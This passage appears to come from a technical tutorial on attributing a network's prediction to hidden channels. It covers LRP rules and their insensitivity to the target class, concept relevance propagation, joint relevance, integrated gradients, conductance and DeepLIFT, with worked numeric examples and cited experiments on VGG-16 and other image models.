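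Only the rules applied above a channel's layer affect its score. Binder and colleagues' recipe uses only rule 0 in the dense layers, so the relevance at the bottom of those layers equals activation times gradient. The gamma rule changes scores only below that point. An analyst who reports LRP scores for a channel therefore needs to state which rule was used in each layer between the channel and the target.

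### Deep Taylor decomposition

Dividing relevance in proportion to contributions is intuitive, but that alone is no reason to prefer one rule over another. The usual theoretical justification is deep Taylor decomposition, which applies a first-order Taylor approximation to each unit separately instead of to the whole network.

The method treats a unit's relevance as a function of the activations below it. The exact function is complicated because the relevance also depends on everything above the unit, so the method approximates it as the unit's activation times a factor cₖ that it treats as constant. It then looks for a root point, a nearby set of lower activations at which this approximation is 0. Each input's share of the relevance is its actual activation minus its value at the root point, multiplied by the slope of the approximation with respect to that input.

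Each choice of root point produces a rule. For the z-plus rule in the example, the search lowers A and keeps B fixed. B's mean stays at 1, so the sum inside the ReLU reaches 0 when A's mean falls from 2 to 1. A's share is (2 − 1) × 3 = 3, and B's share is 0 because z-plus uses B's own activation as its baseline. In a network without biases, rule 0 corresponds to shrinking all activations proportionally towards zero. The gamma rule falls between these two, shrinking inputs with positive weights faster than the others.

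This makes the hidden baseline of each rule explicit, which helps in interpreting a score, but it doesn't settle which baseline is right. Treating cₖ as constant is also an assumption, because cₖ depends on the network's activations too. Xiong and colleagues still cited deep Taylor decomposition as the mathematical justification of LRP in 2026, but the strongest theoretical criticism of LRP applies to the z-plus rule that the framework prescribes for layers following a ReLU.

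### Insensitivity to the target

The criticism grew out of a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, from the output down, and recomputed the attribution maps at each stage. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as the weights are randomised. In a related test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

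The plain gradient passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to 0 at every ReLU, produced nearly the same map however many layers were random. Input times Gradient gave a mixed result. Its maps still looked like the image, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the ranking included the sign, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Because of the equivalence above, this result also applies to rule 0 in ReLU networks, apart from differences in how the two methods handle max pooling.

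*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) extended the test to LRP's other rules and explained why some of them fail. Under the z-plus rule, every unit passes its relevance down in shares that are never negative. Repeating this layer after layer mixes the relevance until the result hardly depends on where it started.

For example, suppose each layer has two units. The first upper unit passes 70% of its relevance to the left unit below and 30% to the right unit, and the second passes 40% and 60%. The left unit below receives 70% of the relevance if it all starts on the first upper unit and 40% if it all starts on the second, a difference of 30 percentage points. With the same shares in every layer, the difference shrinks to 9 points after two layers, 2.7 after three and about 0.2 after five. Under rule 0, the first unit could instead pass down 150% and −50%, and the difference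 would then grow by 10% with each layer.

Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the choice of target and the weights of the upper layers can change the overall size or sign of the scores, but not the relative scores of the units.

The effect was large in real networks. For one image, the z-plus maps that VGG-16 produced for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were almost identical. Sixt and colleagues also started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and measured the cosine similarity between the results (1 means the vectors point the same way). Every modified method except rule 0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99. In convolutional layers, they compared the channels' scores at each position separately, so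 the finding applies to channel rankings as well as heatmaps.

The rules differ in how far the result applies to them:

- Rule 0 is unaffected, because it equals activation times gradient and its shares can be negative.
- Z-plus falls directly under the theorem.
- The alpha-beta rule can produce negative shares, so the theorem doesn't cover it when β is above 0. In the experiments it still converged at the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. Much larger values prevented this but gave noisy maps.
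- The gamma rule also allows negative shares, but it behaves more like z-plus as γ increases.

Mixing rules only partly helps. Sixt and colleagues tested rule 0 in the dense layers with the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. In VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed the maps, but mainly by making some regions stronger or weaker, while the pattern within each region stayed much the same. In ResNet-50, which averages over all positions just before its single dense layer, the mixture did not solve the problem. For channels far below the output, a mixed-rule ranking at a given position may therefore depend little on the particular class.

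*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports this distinction. In its image experiments, randomizing the network's weights changed the attributions from every method that left the gradient unmodified, and also those from DeepLIFT.

### Replies to the randomisation tests

Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped create LRP, argue that researchers have read too much into these tests. They compared attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by blurring the 30 regions that each method scored highest and measuring how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, Input times Gradient and integrated gradients, even though they had done worse on the randomisation test.

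Part of their explanation is that the randomisation test favours noisy maps. The test usually compares maps with a similarity index that depends on how strongly they vary together. Two maps of unrelated noise have almost no covariance, so their similarity score is low and the method that produced them passes easily. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the network.

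Binder and colleagues also show that randomising a network's upper layers leaves much of its behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in another group of the same size, then by their formula the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution to a unit with random weights. Skip connections preserve even more of the network's behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should not have changed much.

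These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomizing the weights changes the map at all. Their LRP maps use different rules at different depths, so the maps aren't evidence that z-plus works when applied throughout a network.

These arguments also don't remove the problem that Sixt and colleagues found. The cat and spaniel maps came from the same trained network, with no random weights, and the alignment of random relevance vectors doesn't depend on the similarity index. The blurring test could also miss the problem because, as Sixt and colleagues point out, images in the common datasets contain objects of only one class. In such an image, a map that highlights the object for every class will still lead the experimenter to blur the right regions.

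The choice of images also affects the randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on composite images of several objects, using networks trained to respond to only one of them. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed, because their maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network. When a method fails the test on ordinary photographs, the failure may therefore be partly due to the task.

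Later work has not resolved the concerns about the modified methods. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that their maps represent the input information used in a decision rather than scores of the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists failed sanity checks as the typical fault of backpropagation with modified rules, and gives guided backpropagation as its example. A quick check for any combination of rules is to score the same channels for two unrelated classes. If the two rankings are nearly identical, the scores mostly reflect which channels were active and how the lower layers are wired, so they can't explain why the network preferred one class to the other.

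## Tracing relevance through a chosen channel

LRP gives each channel in a layer one score for the chosen class. That score sums the channel's contributions through all the channels above it, so it can't show which of them the channel contributed to.

Take a new example with two channels, P and Q, in a later layer and two channels, A and B, in the layer below. For one class, P has a relevance of 6, of which 4 comes from A and 2 from B. Q has a relevance of −2, of which −3 comes from A and +1 from B. A's total is therefore 4 − 3 = 1 and B's is 2 + 1 = 3. A supplies two thirds of P's relevance, but an analyst who saw only the totals might assume that B was P's main input.

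### Concept relevance propagation

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues separate these routes in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2023). They call the pattern that a channel detects a concept. Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), adds one step to LRP:

1. Run LRP from the class down to the layer that contains the chosen channel.
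2. Set the relevance of every other channel in that layer to 0, at all positions.
3. Continue LRP downwards from what is left.
4. In the lower layer, add up each channel's relevance over all positions.

Keeping only P gives 4 for A and 2 for B. Keeping only Q gives −3 for A and 1 for B. LRP's rules are linear in the relevance they pass down, so the results for P and Q add up to the ordinary LRP scores of 1 and 3. Each chosen channel needs its own pass through the layers below it, but these passes can share the calculation for the layers above.

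The same step works with activation times gradient, because rule 0 gives identical scores in a ReLU network. The score of a lower neuron i through channel P is then

score of i through P = aᵢ × Σₚ (∂T/∂aₚ) × (∂aₚ/∂aᵢ)

where p runs over the positions of P. This is the chain rule with only P's terms kept.

If the pass continues to the pixels, it produces a heatmap showing where the chosen channel's evidence lies in the image. Analysts can also keep selected channels in several layers at once, which restricts the result to paths that go through all of them.

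Achtibat and colleagues used the method to break down one channel in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which they labelled "animal on branch" after looking at example images. For a photograph of a colourful bee-eater bird, they traced the channel's relevance back through the two layers below and kept the two strongest inputs at each step. Some of these lower channels responded to horizontal wood and brown, knobby textures, and others to colourful feathers and threads. The graph applies only to this photograph, since a furry animal could activate the same channel through different lower channels. Circuit discovery in language models builds similar graphs.

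### Why a channel fired and what it carried to the class

An analyst can explain why the later channel fired by starting the backward pass from its activation, as the interactive display of GoogLeNet by Olah and colleagues did when a user clicked on a channel. Starting instead from the channel's relevance to a class, as CRP does, explains what contributed to the class through that channel.

For a single neuron, the two results differ only by a constant factor. Suppose Q is active at one position, with an activation of 2, to which A contributes 3 and B contributes −1. A pass from the activation gives A and B those contributions as scores. If Q's relevance is −2, a pass from the relevance multiplies the scores by −1, giving A −3 and B +1. Q counts against the class, so A also counts against it by exciting Q, while B helps the class by inhibiting Q.

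When a channel is active at several positions, the ranking of the channels that drive it can depend on whether the trace starts from its activations or its relevance. Suppose P has an activation of 2 at each of two positions, driven only by A on the left and only by B on the right. Starting from the sum of P's activations gives A and B 2 each. Now suppose the class depends more on the left position, so P has a relevance of 4 there and 2 on the right. Starting from P's relevance then gives A 4 and B 2.

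The choice of LRP rule also limits what the trace can show. Xiong and colleagues, who followed the original CRP recipe for VGG-16, used the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers. Under this rule, a trace includes the channels that helped activate the chosen channel but omits those that inhibited it, as B inhibits Q.

Channels that respond to similar features can have relevance of opposite sign for the same class. Achtibat and colleagues examined four VGG-16 channels that all respond to buttons or keys. On a photograph of a remote control, the channels' activation maps were partly similar, but the two channels for round buttons had mostly positive relevance for the correct class, the channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and the fourth channel had no relevance. On a photograph of a laptop, the signs were almost reversed. Merging the four channels because they activate together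 would have hidden a difference that the network uses.

*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses both activation and relevance scores on a network that predicts how active a stretch of DNA is in different cell types of the zebrafish embryo. The activation shows what a unit detects, and the relevance also reflects how the later layers use the unit for each cell type. Before testing the relevance scores, the procedure subtracts each unit's average relevance over all cell types, because a contribution shared by all of them can't explain a difference between them. A unit can also look highly relevant to a prediction by chance, so the procedure tests groups of units over many sequences and limits the probability of any false finding.

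### Relevance maximisation

Interpreting a trace from channel 102 to channel 361 requires knowing what the two channels detect. Researchers usually collect the images that activate a channel most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues propose relevance maximisation, which instead collects the images in which the channel has the highest relevance to a chosen class. It ranks the images by either the sum of the channel's relevance over all positions or its largest relevance at any one position.

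A version of VGG-16 with batch normalisation was classifying a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. The images that most activated several of the network's channels, the most relevant ones in the watermarked area, showed white strokes of many kinds. The images in which those channels were most relevant showed white strokes in written characters, which suggested that the network was using the watermark as evidence for a safe.

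To test this, the researchers set the 20 most relevant channels in that area to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence. The channels contributed to the prediction but did not determine it, so the network must also have recognised the safe by other features.

Relevance maximisation also showed that the network used one of these channels, number 361, for other classes. The channel was highly relevant to watermarked images in several of them, including whistles, mops and can openers. It also responded to the whiskers in images of pumas and the web in images of spider webs. Deleting the channel to stop the network relying on watermarks could therefore damage legitimate predictions.

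Relevance maximisation leaves out images that activate a channel strongly when the channel doesn't contribute to the class score. It is therefore suitable for describing how a channel contributes to a class, but it can miss some of what activates the channel.

A user study tested CRP heatmaps together with examples selected by relevance. Achtibat and colleagues trained two image classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a black border around the image. They showed explanations to 25 crowdworkers per method and asked whether the border had affected the prediction. With CRP, participants recognised 89% of the cases where it had and 73% of those where it had not. The figures were 75% and 53% for Grad-CAM, and 54% and 50% for integrated gradients, which is close to guessing. Participants rated the CRP explanations the least clear. The study supports showing people examples of what a channel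 detects, but it didn't check whether the relevance passed between individual channels was correct.

### Joint, marginal and conditional relevance

CRP is defined as a procedure, so it is hard to say exactly what quantity a masked pass computes. Xiong and colleagues define the quantity first, using paths that contain one neuron from each layer. A path's relevance is the relevance of its output neuron multiplied by the share that LRP passes down at each step. When the total is scaled to 1, the scores follow rules like those of probability, except that they can be negative.

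The joint relevance of two channels is the sum over all paths that go through both. In the example, P and Q have a total relevance of 6 − 2 = 4, so dividing each contribution by 4 gives the joint scores.

| | Through P | Through Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 1 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| From B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Total | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The totals are the marginal relevances, which are the ordinary LRP scores of single channels after scaling. Conditional relevance is a joint score divided by a marginal one. Given P, the relevance of A is 1/1.5, so A's share of P's relevance is two thirds. Given Q, the relevance of A is 1.5 and that of B is −0.5. These still add up to 1, but they aren't ordinary proportions because one is negative and the other is greater than 1.

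Conditional scores, unlike joint scores, are divided by the marginal relevance, so they become unreliable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If A contributed 4 through P and −4 through Q, its marginal relevance would be 0. Xiong and colleagues set the conditional relevance to 0 in that case, although both joint scores are large.

Relevance maximisation finds the image with the highest joint relevance of a channel and a class. A CRP heatmap shows each pixel's joint relevance with the chosen channel and the class.

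Under this definition, an analyst who traces a network one layer at a time, picking the most relevant upper channel and then its most relevant input, can miss the pair with the highest joint relevance. Suppose one upper channel has a relevance of 6 drawn equally from six lower channels, and another has a relevance of 5 drawn from just one. The layer-by-layer search picks the first channel and finds a pair with a joint relevance of 1, missing the pair with 5. Xiong and colleagues note that such searches often miss the strongest pair.

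### Testing joint relevance in VGG-16

Xiong and colleagues checked joint relevance against interventions by removing channels from a trained VGG-16 and measuring the output for the correct class. For a pair of channels in different layers, they added the drops from removing each channel alone and subtracted the drop from removing both. If the two channels act independently, the result is 0. If the lower channel acts only through the upper one, the result equals the drop from removing the lower channel alone.

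They calculated the correlation between this measure and each method's scores for 100 random ImageNet photographs, then averaged the correlations. They repeated the test with clusters of image positions with similar activations, in the first and last of the network's five blocks.

| Score for a pair | Channels | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Sum of the two LRP scores | 0.0005 | 0.33 |
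| Drop from removing both | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Sum of activations | 0.0005 | 0.16 |

The lead for channels is large partly because the alternatives were weak. Adding two LRP scores can't show whether one channel contributes to the other. In the example, the sum is 1 + 6 = 7 for A and P but 3 + 6 = 9 for B and P, although A contributes twice as much to P as B does. The lead was small for clusters, where the alternatives did better.

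A correlation of 0.53 also leaves most of the variation between pairs unexplained. In a small network for handwritten digits, joint relevance under rule 0 had a correlation of 0.95 for pairs of hidden neurons, but only 0.45 for triples that also included a pixel. The intervention measure is also imperfect, because it can be nonzero for two channels that don't feed each other if they are redundant with respect to the output.

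### From an image region to its channels

CRP starts with a channel and shows where in the image its evidence lies. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) starts with a region, such as a dog's head, and finds the channels that carry its evidence to the class. Both use the same table of joint scores, in which a channel's CRP scores form a row and a region's relevance scores form a column.

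The calculation first finds what share of each neuron's evidence comes from the region. Pixels inside the region have a share of 1 and all others have 0. Each later neuron's share is the average of its inputs' shares, weighted by the proportions in which LRP would divide the neuron's relevance among them, so one forward pass gives the shares for the entire network. The channel's score for the region is the sum, over all positions, of each neuron's share times its relevance to the class. The shares are true proportions only under rules, such as z-plus, that never assign an input a negative portion of the relevance.

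Gibaru and Nyiri applied this to VGG-16 on 200 photographs of cats and dogs, using annotations to divide each image into head, body and background. The results below are medians. With z-plus, the head covered 21% of the image and accounted for 42% of the class's logit. Half of the head's evidence, about a fifth of the logit, went through only 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. Three layers earlier, half went through 65 of 512 channels. In the ten leading channels for the head, 76% of the evidence came from the head, and only three of these channels were also among the ten leading channels for the body.

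A second rule, which gives more weight to positive contributions in more active neurons, spread the head's evidence over more channels. Half of it went through 31 channels in the last convolutional layer and 87 in the earlier one. The evidence is therefore concentrated under both this rule and z-plus, but the number of channels depends on the rule. All the images showed pets, and the sample excluded photographs in which the animal's body was barely visible.

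Gibaru and Nyiri state that these figures are not a causal test of the channels, because they did not remove the 24 channels to see whether the network could still recognise the animal. Z-plus is also insensitive to the target class. In a separate test on 50 photographs, it ranked the pixels almost identically for the network's top two predicted classes, with a rank correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.76 for rule 0. The 24 channels may therefore be the ones that respond to heads, whichever animal the network predicts.

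## Integrated gradients at a hidden layer

LRP scores depend on the rule the analyst picks for each layer, but integrated gradients needs no such rules. It moves the network gradually from a baseline to its actual state and adds up the effect of each small move on the target, so the scores depend on the baseline and the path. For the pixels of an image, the obvious path is a straight line from the baseline image to the actual one. A hidden layer has two obvious paths, and they can give a channel different scores.

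### Adding up small changes

Let neuron i have the activation rᵢ at the baseline and aᵢ on the actual image. On a straight line between the two states, every neuron has covered the same fraction t of its distance at any moment, so its activation is rᵢ + t(aᵢ − rᵢ). The score is the neuron's whole change times the average gradient along the line:

score of neuron i = (aᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂T/∂aᵢ dt

Here ∂T/∂aᵢ is the gradient at the point t. Activation times gradient uses only the gradient at t = 1, the end of the line.

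Completeness follows from the chain rule. When t increases by a small amount dt, neuron i changes by (aᵢ − rᵢ)dt, and the target changes by

dT = Σᵢ ∂T/∂aᵢ × (aᵢ − rᵢ) dt

These changes from t = 0 to t = 1 add up to the target's total change, which is its value at the actual activations minus its value at the baseline. Neuron i's score is the sum of its terms, so the scores of all the neurons add up to this total change.

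In the two-channel network with a baseline of zero, A contributes 6t and B contributes −2t, so the sum inside the ReLU is 4t − 1. The ReLU is off until t = 1/4 and on for the remaining three quarters of the path. A therefore scores 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 and B scores 0.75 × −2 = −1.5. These add up to 3, as completeness requires. The bias of −1 gets no score and affects the other scores only by keeping the ReLU off for the first quarter of the path. Neither score equals the effect of removing that channel alone (3 for A and −2 for B), since the path raises both channels together.

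Averaging the gradient deals with saturation, because the path crosses the range in which the target still responds. It also removes the jump at a threshold. For the target z = max(y − 1, 0), the score of y is now exactly z. The scores can still be unstable. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that in networks with ReLU or max units there may be no fixed limit on how fast a score changes as the image changes.

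The gradient also has to exist at almost every point of the path, so the path can cross a kink but can't run along one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of the maximum of two inputs that both rise from 0 to 1. The inputs are equal along the whole path, so the partial derivatives don't exist and the method gives no score.

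### The straight line and conductance

A hidden layer divides the network into a lower part, which turns the image into activations, and an upper part, which turns the activations into the target. An analyst can treat the activations as the input of the upper part and draw a straight line between their baseline and actual values, as in the example. Alternatively, the analyst can move the image in a straight line from a baseline image to the actual one and compute the activations along the way. The path of the activations then usually bends, because the ReLUs below the layer switch on or off at different points.

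Dhamdhere and colleagues let the image move and called the resulting score conductance. They began with the integrated gradients of the pixels. A pixel affects the target through the neurons of the hidden layer, so the chain rule splits its score into one part for each neuron. A neuron's conductance is the sum of its parts over all pixels p, where xₚ is the pixel's actual value and xₚ′ its baseline value:

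conductance of neuron i = Σₚ (xₚ − xₚ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂T/∂aᵢ × ∂aᵢ/∂xₚ dt

Before they are summed, the parts form a heatmap of the pixels that contribute through the neuron. In GoogLeNet, Dhamdhere and colleagues found an early-layer channel whose heatmaps highlighted glare in photographs of different classes, and a later channel whose heatmaps highlighted red regions.

The formula seems to require the derivative of every neuron with respect to every pixel. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add several gradient operators to their software and found that the calculation didn't scale well. Lundstrom and colleagues suspect that this is because standard programs are built to find the gradient of one output with respect to many inputs, whereas this calculation also has many outputs.

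Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the pixel derivatives are unnecessary. Their proof has three steps:

1. The pixel's value at point t is xₚ(t) = xₚ′ + t(xₚ − xₚ′), so xₚ − xₚ′ equals its rate of change, dxₚ/dt.
2. This rate is constant, so both it and the sum over pixels can move inside the integral:

   conductance of neuron i = ∫₀¹ ∂T/∂aᵢ × (Σₚ ∂aᵢ/∂xₚ × dxₚ/dt) dt

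3. By the chain rule, the bracket is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes along the path:

   conductance of neuron i = ∫₀¹ ∂T/∂aᵢ × daᵢ/dt dt

The last line is the formula for path integrated gradients, the version of the method that allows any path, applied to the layer's activations. On a straight line, daᵢ/dt is always aᵢ − rᵢ, so the formula reduces to the one at the start of this section. Conductance is complete for the same reason, since at each moment the neurons' terms add up to the change in the target.

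A program replaces the integral with a sum over n steps. It runs the network on n evenly spaced images between the baseline and the actual image, records each neuron's activation and gradient, and computes

conductance of neuron i ≈ Σₖ (∂T/∂aᵢ at step k) × (aᵢ at step k − aᵢ at step k−1)

where k runs from 1 to n. Ordinary backpropagation supplies the gradients, and subtracting successive activations replaces the pixel derivatives.

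Lundstrom and colleagues adapt this sum to score neurons for one region of an image. At each step they move only the pixels in that region towards their actual values and measure how much each neuron responds. In a photograph with two traffic lights, they drew a box around the right-hand light, scored the neurons of one convolutional layer for that box, and set the top 1% to zero. The pixel attributions moved from the right-hand light to the left-hand one, while the network's confidence stayed high (0.981 before and 0.996 after). When they instead zeroed the top 1% of neurons ranked by ordinary conductance, the attributions scattered over a wide area. The example suggests that the regional score finds neurons specific to the region.

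### A case where the paths disagree

Suppose that an input x rises from 0 to 1 and that a hidden layer has two neurons:

h₁ = x and h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1)

The target is the product of the two neurons, h₁ × h₂. Both neurons are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so the target rises from 0 to 1.

On the straight line, both activations equal t. The gradient with respect to each neuron is the other neuron's activation, which averages 0.5 along the line, so each neuron scores 0.5. More generally, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that integrated gradients divides a product of powers among the inputs in proportion to their exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂ with a baseline of zero, x₁ receives a share of 100/101, whereas the Shapley value would give each input half.

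Conductance follows the activations as x rises. Neuron h₂ stays at 0 until x reaches 0.5, then climbs to 1 while h₁ goes from 0.5 to 1. The gradient for h₂ is h₁, which averages 0.75 during this climb, so h₂ scores 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. The gradient for h₁ is h₂, which is 0 in the first half and averages 0.5 in the second, when h₁ rises by 0.5. Neuron h₁ therefore scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Both pairs of scores are complete. The straight-line scores depend only on the activations at the line's two ends and on the later layers, so they suit an analysis of how those layers use a given set of activations. Conductance also depends on the order in which the earlier layers produced those activations. Here it gives h₂ more because h₂ rose late along the path, when h₁, which multiplies it, was already large.

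The straight line's drawback is that it can pass through activations that the network never produces. In this example it includes h₁ = h₂ = 0.5, but no value of x gives that pair, since h₂ is 0 when h₁ is 0.5. Conductance uses only activations that some image produces. With a black baseline, though, those images are darkened copies of the photograph, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

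### Internal influence

A related score, internal influence, averages the gradient over the same images as conductance but leaves out the change in activation:

internal influence of neuron i = ∫₀¹ ∂T/∂aᵢ dt

Internal influence is an average sensitivity, and its sign can be wrong if it is read as a contribution. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden unit equal to −x whose value passes unchanged to the output. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The output's gradient with respect to the unit is 1 throughout, so the internal influence is +1, while the conductance is 1 × −1 = −1.

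A ReLU neuron's activation can't be negative, but the same error occurs if it is lower on the image than at the baseline. For example, if the neuron is ReLU(1 − x) and the target equals the neuron, both can fall from 1 at the baseline to 0 on the image, yet the internal influence is again +1.

Internal influence also depends on the arbitrary scale of a neuron's activations. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. The neuron's activation doubles and its gradient halves, so its conductance stays the same but its internal influence halves.

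Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, had defined the measure more generally, as the average gradient over any set of inputs. For a single image it is the plain gradient, and for all the images of a class it describes what the network responds to in that class. They also applied the measure to the difference between two class outputs, to find out what separates sports cars from convertibles. The most influential channel mostly responded to the top of the car.

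An average sensitivity can be useful for this kind of summary. Leino and colleagues took a layer of 4,096 neurons in VGG-16 and kept only those with the largest positive and negative influence on a class. For five randomly chosen classes, the reduced networks made no false identifications and recognised 71% to 95% of the class's images, compared with 14% to 65% for the full network. Choosing neurons by activation gave 21% to 79%. The researchers tried many combinations of neuron counts and reported the best, which inflates the results for both selection methods.

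### Choosing a baseline

For pixels, Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) recommended a baseline that contains no signal and on which the target is close to 0, so that the attributions add up to nearly all of the target's value on the input image. An image of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed change can also have an elephant score of 0, but the attributions for "elephant" would then partly reflect the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions.

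With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the photograph never changes along the path, so it scores 0 even if it matters to the output. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network identifying a blackbird. Their remedies include averaging the scores from a black and a white baseline, and averaging the scores over many training images used as baselines. With several baselines, the averaged scores add up to the target's value at the input minus its average value over the baselines. A hidden neuron is less affected by the problem, since its activation can change when the pixels around the bird brighten.

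Shrikumar and colleagues suggested in 2017 that analysts choose a baseline by asking what they want to measure differences against, and this question applies at any layer. For DNA sequences, they used the background frequencies of the four letters, or averaged over shuffled copies of the sequence.

At a hidden layer, the straight line can start from zero activations or from the activations on a baseline image. Suppose biases in the lower layers give A a mean of 1 and B a mean of 0 on a black image. Then y is 2 at the baseline, and the ReLU stays on along the whole line. A scores (2 − 1) × 3 = 3 and B scores (1 − 0) × −2 = −2. These scores add up to 1, the rise in y from 2 to 3. When the line starts from zero, A scores 4.5 and B scores −1.5.

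The choice of baseline also affects comparisons between layers. With zero activations as the baseline, the scores' total differs from layer to layer, because the target's baseline value depends on the biases above the chosen layer. The total is the same with a baseline image, provided that all the information from the image to the target passes through each layer being compared.

### Steps and cost

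Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in the target and increasing the number of steps if they don't. In the example with h₁ and h₂, ten steps give conductances of 0.3 and 0.8, which total 1.1 instead of 1. With 100 steps they are 0.255 and 0.755, which total 1.01. The check can miss errors that cancel, because it uses only the total.

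Computing time is proportional to the number of steps, because each step needs a forward and a backward pass. A single set of passes gives the conductance of every neuron in every layer, since each backward pass produces all their gradients. Using straight lines takes more computation to cover the whole network, because every layer has its own line and needs its own set of passes, although these run only through the part of the network above that layer. With either method, 50 steps take about 50 times as long as activation times gradient.

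### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues designed for the same kind of comparison with a reference, avoids the repeated passes. The program runs the network once on the reference and once on the actual input and records how much every unit changed. A unit's multiplier is its contribution to the target divided by its own change, so it plays the part of a gradient over a large step. Multipliers combine from layer to layer just as gradients do:

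multiplier from i to T = Σₖ (multiplier from i to k) × (multiplier from k to T)

For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU or another nonlinearity with one input, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in output divided by the change in input, which is the average slope between the two states. One backward pass then gives all the multipliers, and each unit's score is its multiplier times its change.

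In the two-channel network with a reference of zero, the sum inside the ReLU goes from −1 to 3 and y goes from 0 to 3, so the ReLU's multiplier is 3/4. A therefore scores 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 and B scores −1.5. The straight-line path gives the same scores, as it always does when a single nonlinearity separates the layer from the target.

With several nonlinearities in a row, the Rescale rule only approximates integrated gradients, because the product of two average slopes is generally not the average of their product. Ancona and colleagues found that the approximation is usually good, especially for simple models.

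DeepLIFT's Rescale rule fails when a network multiplies activations, as the gates of many recurrent networks do. The rule covers nonlinearities with one input, so at a product the backward pass uses the ordinary gradient. In the example with h₁ and h₂, both gradients are 1 at the end of the path, so each neuron scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, although the target rose by only 1. Ancona and colleagues use a similar product of two ReLUs to show that DeepLIFT loses completeness, and report that it failed to produce meaningful results on recurrent networks with such gates.

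Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a second rule, RevealCancel, for when positive and negative contributions offset each other. It measures the effect of the positive contributions before and after adding the negative ones, and averages the two effects. In the two-channel network, this gives A a score of 4 and B a score of −1, the same as their Shapley values. When the output is the smaller of two inputs, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule credit only one input, while RevealCancel gives each input half the credit. Shrikumar and colleagues still prefer the Rescale rule when contributions too weak to activate a neuron are noise, because RevealCancel can assign them a score.

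### Implementation invariance once a layer is fixed

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights and layers. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give the inputs identical scores in both, a property they call implementation invariance. Integrated gradients has it, because gradients depend only on the function. DeepLIFT doesn't, as their example of two equivalent networks shows:

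f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Both networks output 0 when x₁ is below 1, and otherwise they perform the same subtraction. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1. The table gives the scores of the two inputs and the two hidden-layer neurons, relative to a baseline where both inputs are 0.

| Scores | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
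| Inputs, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Hidden neurons, conductance | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Hidden neurons, straight line | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues make the same objection to LRP, but it applies to only some of its rules. Rule 0 equals activation times gradient in a ReLU network, so it assigns the inputs scores of 3 and −1 in both cases. A version that leaves the bias out of the denominator gives the same scores as the Rescale rule and breaks invariance.

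The property needs restating for hidden neurons, because a hidden layer is itself part of one implementation. The first neuron has an activation of 3 in f and 2 in g, so there is no reason to expect equal scores, and the straight line gives different ones. Conductance gives equal scores here only because each input reaches the target through a single neuron, so that neuron's score equals the input's. Replacing the first neuron with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, would give each copy half the conductance.

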